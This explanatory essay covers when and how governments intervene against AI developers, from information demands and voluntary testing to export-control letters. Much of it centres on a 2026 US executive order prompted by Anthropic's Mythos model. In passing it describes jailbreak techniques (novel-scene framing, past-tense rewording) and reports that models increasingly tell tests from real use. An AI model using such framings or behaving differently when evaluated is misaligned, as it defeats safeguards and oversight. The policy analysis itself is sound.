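# When and why governments act against AI developers

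## What governments can do to an AI developer

AI developers answer to many public bodies. An intervention is a deliberate act by one of these bodies that changes, or openly tries to change, what a developer does. From mildest to harshest, interventions include public warnings, demands for information, formal investigations, voluntary commitments, exclusion from government contracts, fines, binding rules, stop orders and bans. This ranking is rough, because a fine of several billion euros can hurt a company more than a rule it already follows, and companies sometimes make voluntary commitments under threat.

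### Models and safeguards

A frontier developer is a company that makes frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To train a model, the developer's computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs tasks well. The developer releases the model by making it available to people outside the company. Some developers offer the model as an online service and keep the weights to themselves, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. The difference matters to a government because a developer can quickly shut down its own service but can't recall weights that other people have copied.

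A safeguard is a measure meant to keep a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, such as presenting a forbidden request as a scene from a novel. No developer has had perfect safeguards. The UK government said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that safeguards at the time could not prevent determined people from misusing AI systems.

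### Warnings, questions and investigations

A government can issue a public warning without following any procedure. At a daily press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

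A government can send a demand for information nearly as quickly, but results take much longer. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to send compulsory questions to seven companies that offer chatbots as companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that agency staff often need years to collect the answers, write a report and get permission to publish it.

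In the EU the same power belongs to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that if the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code.

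In a formal investigation, an authority opens a case against a named company over a suspected breach of law. The Commission opened one into the social network X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with X's AI tool Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that predates the AI Act. Earlier cases under that law give a fair idea of how long investigations take. The largest platforms came under its main duties in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case against X within months, but Christoph recalls that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

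US states and individual EU countries can also investigate AI developers. Each US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies under state consumer law without waiting for a federal agency. Each EU country has a data protection authority, which enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Christoph blames slow enforcement on the division of this work among 27 national systems.

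### Promises and contracts

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company to a government that no court can enforce. In the United States, the Commerce Department gathers such promises through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, the federal standards institute. CAISI tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 that let CAISI examine models before release. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*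 reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their deals.

Voluntary commitments can be signed quickly, but their details tend to come later. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Officials did not finish the framework until 3 August, and then did not publish it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and officials and companies met on 3 December to set dates for some of its milestones, the first of them at the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord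 on Thursday* (2026).

Voluntary steps can still come with government pressure, though. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order, S&P Global (2026) reported. EU law has a more orderly process. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a developer can offer during talks to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can then make the offer binding by decision.

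CAISI has no power to give orders. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines its role and that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to heed its findings. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, but it cannot give orders either. The UK government said in its founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The institute sees new models before release because developers have agreed to show them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test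 latest AI models, minister says*.

As a customer, a government can exclude an AI developer from its contracts. The Pentagon, as the US defense department is known, has this power over a very large budget. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. The label applied immediately, but officials allowed six months to phase out the company's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May, Tom's Hardware reported.

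### Fines, rules and orders to stop

The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% maximum for a company that ignores a request for information or denies access for an evaluation. The Commission describes technical talks with the developer as the "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the AI Office may use its other powers if the talks are not sufficient. A fine for a substantive breach would therefore probably come months or years after the first question to the developer.

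A binding rule covers every company within its scope. The US Congress could write one for the whole country, but none of its frontier AI bills has become law yet, and several states have passed their own. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists a California act, in effect since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. California's attorney general enforces that state's act. China's rules come largely from its national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023. The final version took effect that August. It requires a provider whose public service could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm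 with the authorities.

A stop order is a binding order to halt the training, release or use of a model. The US Commerce Department can achieve the same effect with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the legal basis is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models.

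The EU's version is more explicit. Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks the 3% fine. Data protection authorities can achieve a similar result under Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data, even temporarily. A chatbot cannot serve users whose data it may not process, so an authority can take a service offline in its own country while still investigating.

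A ban goes further than a stop order because it outlaws a kind of product or practice for everybody. EU lawmakers have banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content without the consent of the people shown. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, Help Net Security reported. It was part of a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, so the process took a little over a year, which is quick for EU legislation.

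### Why a letter takes hours and a statute takes years

How quickly a government can act against an AI developer depends mostly on how many people must agree and whether the law they need already exists, not on how forceful the action is. A stop order is one of the most forceful actions, yet the Commerce Department can issue one in less time than the FTC gives a company to answer a questionnaire.

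Very few people need to approve an export control letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter requires no formal sign-off from them, S&P Global reported. The June letter was dated 12 June, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the two models. An executive order needs only the president's signature, but it mainly instructs federal agencies, so its immediate effect on a company depends on the powers those agencies already have. Issuing either instrument may take only hours, but the debate beforehand can take longer. Less than two weeks before signing the 2 June order, Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological edge, PBS reported.

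An investigation takes months because the authority has to gather documents, hear the company and build a case that can hold up in court. Passing a statute takes longer. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from June 2026 with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, which was still pending in November. The law firm expects divided government to keep the timing of any AI law uncertain. Even after a law passes, regulators may have to wait before they can enforce it. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its first prohibitions applied in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but the AI Office could not compel a developer to do anything until August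 2026.

Members of Congress can respond faster by questioning a department, which can embarrass it but cannot reverse its order. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June, six days after the action against Anthropic, and a House committee questioned Kessler in public the following month.

Most powers that governments can use quickly depend on slower work done earlier, such as passing a law. The Commerce Department could act within a day because Congress had passed an export control law eight years before, with other goods in mind. That law was a poor fit for AI models. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so a rule about foreigners cut off access to the models for everyone. The FRONTIER Act would create a purpose-built alternative, allowing the Commerce Secretary to issue an "emergency order" suspending a model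 that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Britain is at an earlier stage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and a power to stop them among the gaps in UK law. Ministers had already proposed a clause in October that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. For now, if the institute's testers find a dangerous flaw in a model, they can tell the developer and ministers but cannot delay its release.

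## What makes an event a trigger

A trigger is an event or finding without which a government would have intervened at a different time or not at all. It need not be the most important reason for the intervention, or even a good one.

People often mistake an underlying cause, a legal ground or a pretext for a trigger. The Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk illustrates the differences. The underlying cause was that the military wanted fewer limits on autonomous weapons than the company would accept. A conflict like that can last for years without any intervention. The trigger was Anthropic's refusal to lower its safeguards. The legal ground was the danger to military systems, since the label is not meant for punishing stubborn suppliers. A pretext is a stated reason that did not actually motivate the officials who gave it. The legal ground was a pretext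 if officials never worried about the danger and wanted to punish the refusal.

An event can be both a pretext and a trigger. Officials who have long wanted a measure may wait for something alarming to justify it. If they could not have acted without that justification, the event determined when they acted.

### Why most alarming events change little

The best-known account of why governments act at one moment and not another comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently of each other:

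- **Problems.** Officials come to see some condition as a thing that government should fix, because of new statistics, complaints or a disaster.
- **Proposals.** Specialists write and revise possible measures, often for years, and often before there is a problem to attach them to.
- **Politics.** Elections, changes of staff, the public mood and organised interests make some measures possible and others hopeless.

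Policy tends to change when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called the short period in which advocates can combine them a policy window. A crisis or a new government can open one. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, or the politics are wrong, the window closes without a change in policy. Kingdon also found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. More often it reinforces a worry that officials already had.

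In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that does harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm must be concentrated on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. The timing matters because a government or industry that learns of the event first can prepare its own account before its critics organise. Birkland called these events "potential" because many of them draw little attention.

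Birkland compared what Congress did after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that its response depended in large part on organised groups. Scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better prevention. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and the hearings dealt mostly with relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 had an unusually large effect. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so many proposals already existed, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the spill.

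Later statistical work suggests that such successes are not typical. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared natural disasters with changes in disaster policy across 85 countries over eight years, and found that neither the number nor the severity of disasters was generally associated with better policy. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) found that a mass shooting in a US state leads to about 15% more gun bills there in the following year. For the laws that passed, however, the significant effect was in states with Republican legislatures, which loosened their gun restrictions. So an event can reliably attract attention without determining whether a law passes or whether it tightens or loosens the rules.

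### A test for claims about triggers

If most alarming events lead to no new policy, it takes more than two dates in the right order to show that one of them triggered an intervention. Four conditions make such a claim credible, and each removes a rival explanation:

1. The event came first, and the government knew of it before acting. Otherwise the event can't have influenced the decision.
2. Officials cited the event. Otherwise the link may exist only in the minds of journalists.
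3. Officials had not already drafted or scheduled the measure. If they had, the event may only have coincided with something that was coming anyway.
4. There is an explanation for why similar events brought no such measure. Without one, the claim may rest on a single coincidence.

These conditions are all matters of degree. A statement by a named official before the decision is better evidence than an anonymous recollection afterwards, though either can be a pretext. The condition about drafts is the hardest to apply, because if Kingdon is right, there will nearly always be an earlier draft. A draft without a date is weak evidence against a trigger. Comparing the earlier draft with the final text helps, since the event is more likely to be responsible for whatever is new.

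A claim that meets all four conditions is still not proven, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the event. The test can't separate the effects of two events close together, and it depends on what officials chose to write down or tell reporters. It also doesn't show that an intervention was wise, since governments can respond to real alarms with bad decisions.

### The alarm over Mythos

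The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is a good case to try the test on, because most commentators agree on what set it off. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes it to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to trusted partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

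Senior officials were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model before the public heard of it. They knew of it in February, according to an official cited by Politico and relayed by The Daily Beast. Startmag, an Italian outlet, describes confidential briefings from late February into March for White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. A week before the release, Vance and Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies about the security of AI models and the response to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

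On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. Later that month the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the White House was also looking for a way around the government's ban on Anthropic products so that agencies could use Mythos.

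For a few weeks a much stronger measure seemed possible. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the administration was studying an executive order on new models. They would go through a process and be released once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The FDA, the US drug regulator, can keep a medicine off the market, so Hassett's comparison implied something close to a licence. CSIS notes that the technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back.

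The administration was also arguing about who should be in charge. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly.

### The order Trump cancelled and the order he signed

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the reported reason as a phone call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still had influence with him. Sacks was reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead. According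 to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and cited the lead over China.

Kingdon's three streams of problem, policy and politics describe the episode well. Officials had a problem that frightened them and a finished text, but they lost political support within hours. Days earlier, though, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's own movement had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

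Trump signed the order in private 12 days later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. The signed order cut the period in which the government could see a model early from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and it added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, thought that Sacks had succeeded in delaying the order but failed overall, because Trump signed practically the same document anyway.

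Much of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, concerns the government's own computers. It also gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3, the part that concerns AI developers, gives several departments 60 days to do two things.

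The departments had to create a classified set of standard tests of how good a model is at cyber operations, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government secrets, decides which models are above it. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials. The public might have to wait longer. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

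CSIS doubts that this changed much in practice, since the largest developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. That seems right about Section 3 as written, but officials soon asked for more than it provides. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued its export control order against Anthropic's models. Later that month, before the testing framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

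### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but an official said that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that they had not seen the details of the final version by the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief them.

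Most of what is publicly known comes from people who heard about those briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.

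The exclusion is odd if the worry is hacking, since a developer can't recall an open model. One likely reason is commercial. In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted American open models to be the preferred choice around the world (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). He also defended the decision not to regulate, saying any formal rules would be obsolete 48 hours after going through the process.

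In mid-October, the White House had still not published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system, the outcome Sacks had reportedly warned of in May. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's testing center had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

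### Did Mythos trigger the order?

The claim easily passes the test of timing. Trump signed 56 days after the Treasury's meeting with the banks. The lag, measured from the day a government learns of a trigger, was longer. Officials had known of Mythos since February, so it was at least 94 days, counting from the end of that month. Because officials knew before the public did, Mythos does not quite fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, which requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at the same time.

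The order mentions neither Mythos nor its maker, and its opening section refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. But Hassett named Mythos in the May interview, calling it "the first" of the models that such a process would have to deal with. He is a senior official who spoke publicly, under his own name, four weeks before the signing. That is about as good as this kind of evidence gets, so the claim also passes the test of whether officials cited the event.

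The release of Mythos looks less like a trigger when earlier drafts are considered. Cairncross said in February that his office was already writing an AI security framework, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). Startmag reports that a first draft of an executive order circulated the same month, with security standards for public models, money for defenses against AI-enabled attacks and a larger role for the NSA. One of Axios' sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI systems before governments use them was also being developed before Mythos was released. Some order on AI and cybersecurity would therefore probably have come without Mythos.

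The reported contents of the February draft don't include early government access to unreleased models, though, so the evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Mythos led to the early-access scheme and sped up the rest. Even this is uncertain, because Startmag's account is secondhand and may be incomplete. Some officials also heard of Mythos in February, so the first draft could itself have been a response to it.

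The closest comparison is from November 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese hackers had used its AI tool to automate 80% to 90% of an operation against some 30 organisations. No executive order followed that winter, even though this was a real attack and the case against Mythos was about what the model could do. A reasonable explanation is that the attack had a limited number of victims and was already over, whereas Mythos threatened software that nearly everyone uses, including the banks, and so alarmed a Treasury Secretary with the standing to push for an order. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that Bessent's outsized role may be why the Treasury, which is not an obvious home for cybersecurity, got the clearinghouse. But such explanations are easy to find afterwards. The November attack may also have helped to prompt the February drafts, in which case both events contributed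 to the order. If the claim allows for that, the comparison weakly supports it.

Mythos also can't explain the exact date, because officials were as worried about the model on 21 May, when Trump refused to sign, as on 2 June, when he did. Trump, his staff and a few technology executives argued during the 12 days between, and the clearest result was a shorter review period.

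## The argument over acting early or waiting

The June 2026 executive order was a response to what an AI model could do, and officials disagreed about whether that was reason enough to act. Scott Bessent wanted to move faster, while David Sacks reportedly feared a licensing system. Similar arguments about nuclear power and genetic engineering go back to the 1970s.

The case for acting early has three premises:

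1. A technology is easier to change before people depend on it.
2. Some of the harm it might do is severe and permanent.
3. Clear evidence of the danger may come too late to prevent it.

The case for waiting has four:

1. Governments will know more later.
2. Early rules tend to fit the wrong technology.
3. Rules protect the biggest companies from competitors.
4. Rules cost a country ground to its rivals, above all China.

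Someone could accept all seven points. People mostly disagree about how much each one matters, and that may depend on whether the policy is a reporting rule or a ban.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government can still control it but doesn't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why the cost rises. A technology's effects become clear only as companies sell it and people adjust their lives to it, and by then many of those companies and people have an interest in keeping it as it is.

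The dilemma is as much a reason to wait as to act early, because an early regulator is guessing, although people often cite it in favour of acting early. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He argued that a society should keep several technical options open, choose systems that tolerate mistakes, and avoid depending on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these proposals. Applied to AI, the proposals favour early measures that a government can easily reverse.

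History also suggests that the dilemma is less severe than it sounds. The *UCLA Law Review* article finds that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. New cars and factories often caused harm through pollutants that regulators already knew how to measure. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but they involved a limited number of competent operators, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. In the early 1970s, biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The experiments then resumed under tighter laboratory rules.

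AI has few of these advantages. The same article lists it among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many activities and much of the harm depends on what users do. A rule about "AI" can therefore easily cover both too much and too little. Frontier models are a partial exception because only a few companies can build them, which makes them a little like nuclear plants until a developer publishes a model's weights.

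### Precaution and permanent harm

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify action before the harm is proved. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) objects that this treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a more basic objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), where he calls the strong form "literally paralyzing" because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, if an AI model could speed up the search for new medicines, a government that blocks it may delay treatments that would save lives.

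A weaker form survives this objection. Sunstein has also proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for dangers so uncertain that nobody can assign them a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" in general for regulators to plan around the worst case, though attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. So the case for precaution still needs some reason to take the danger seriously, beyond the fact that somebody can imagine it.

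Permanence also brings in what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company and the regulator learn about the danger partly as the technology expands and partly as time passes. The company wants to expand more than would be best for society, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains.

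In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the best policy is a ceiling on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the ceiling where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. The company pays nothing below the ceiling and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. Any private information the company may have doesn't hurt the public, because if a company that is too eager to expand still stays below the ceiling, it probably knows something worrying, and its restraint helps everyone. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have.

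The result depends on the assumption that expansion is permanent, which is only partly true of AI. Anthropic disabled two models on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026. A developer can't disable a model once its weights are published, and disabling a service that hospitals or banks rely on would be much harder.

Option value can also favour waiting, because laws are hard to reverse too. But waiting preserves an option only if the government can still use it later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies deciding when to adopt AI, cites a test from management research under which a delay counts as a real option only if the downside is limited and a meaningful decision remains at the end. A government's delay may not meet those conditions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing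 borders does the most good at the start, when officials know the least.

Whether to act early or wait therefore depends on whether knowledge or harm arrives faster. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws the same conclusion for climate policy, where waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and early action is better in the reverse case. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) supports a middle course, finding that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

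### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI policymakers' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Over 100 experts contributed to the report, which is part of a series that governments started after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge worried that control gets harder with time. AI adds a further difficulty, because by the time researchers understand one model, companies may have replaced it with a more capable one.

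Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that waiting reliably produces knowledge, which weakens the case for it. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Researchers have bypassed safeguards just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions found that models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The companies hold much of the remaining evidence, since they know what problems came up in training and have models more capable than the public ones. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

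In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demands for evidence can be used to delay action. They quote three statements that the evidence is too weak to justify action: one from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

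The resemblance between calls for more evidence on AI and the tobacco industry's arguments is striking, but it doesn't prove much, because people who honestly lack evidence use the same words as people who are hiding it. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and there is no comparable body of evidence that AI causes mass casualties. Casper and colleagues also object that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article wrong.

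In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because that rule is how a government would learn more. They list 15 process rules.

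The decisions of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have roughly followed this distinction. In 2024 he vetoed the bill those members of Congress had opposed, which would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He said that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed the state's current act, which mainly imposes publishing and reporting duties.

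Developers might reply that the paperwork is a burden, and that whatever they report will be used to justify harsher rules. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They accept that reporting might lead to harsher rules, but only if the information persuaded policymakers, and they regard that as the purpose of evidence-based policy. That seems right, though a company with something to hide would still have reason to object.

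The two camps are closer on this point than they sound. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, and it also recommended incident reporting. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 international report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, likewise says that reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research on risks. One way to tell whether a demand for evidence is sincere or a delaying tactic is to ask whether the person making it supports any measure that would produce evidence.

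### Bad rules and big companies

Early rules can also target a technology that is about to change. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that existing AI regulation grew out of concerns about older "big data" systems and is poorly suited to large language models. It recommends regulating particular uses case by case instead. The EU's AI Act is a good example of the problem. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, it had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add one during the negotiations. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) finds examples of over-extension in early attempts to regulate the internet too.

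The usual reply is that governments can correct their mistakes. EU lawmakers corrected the AI Act before passing it and amended it again within about two years of its entry into force. But a law can also become hard to remove, because officials, auditors and compliance departments come to depend on it, much as users come to depend on a technology. This is a good reason to prefer narrow rules with expiry dates, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because AI keeps changing while governments wait and a rule written later may be just as out of date when it takes effect.

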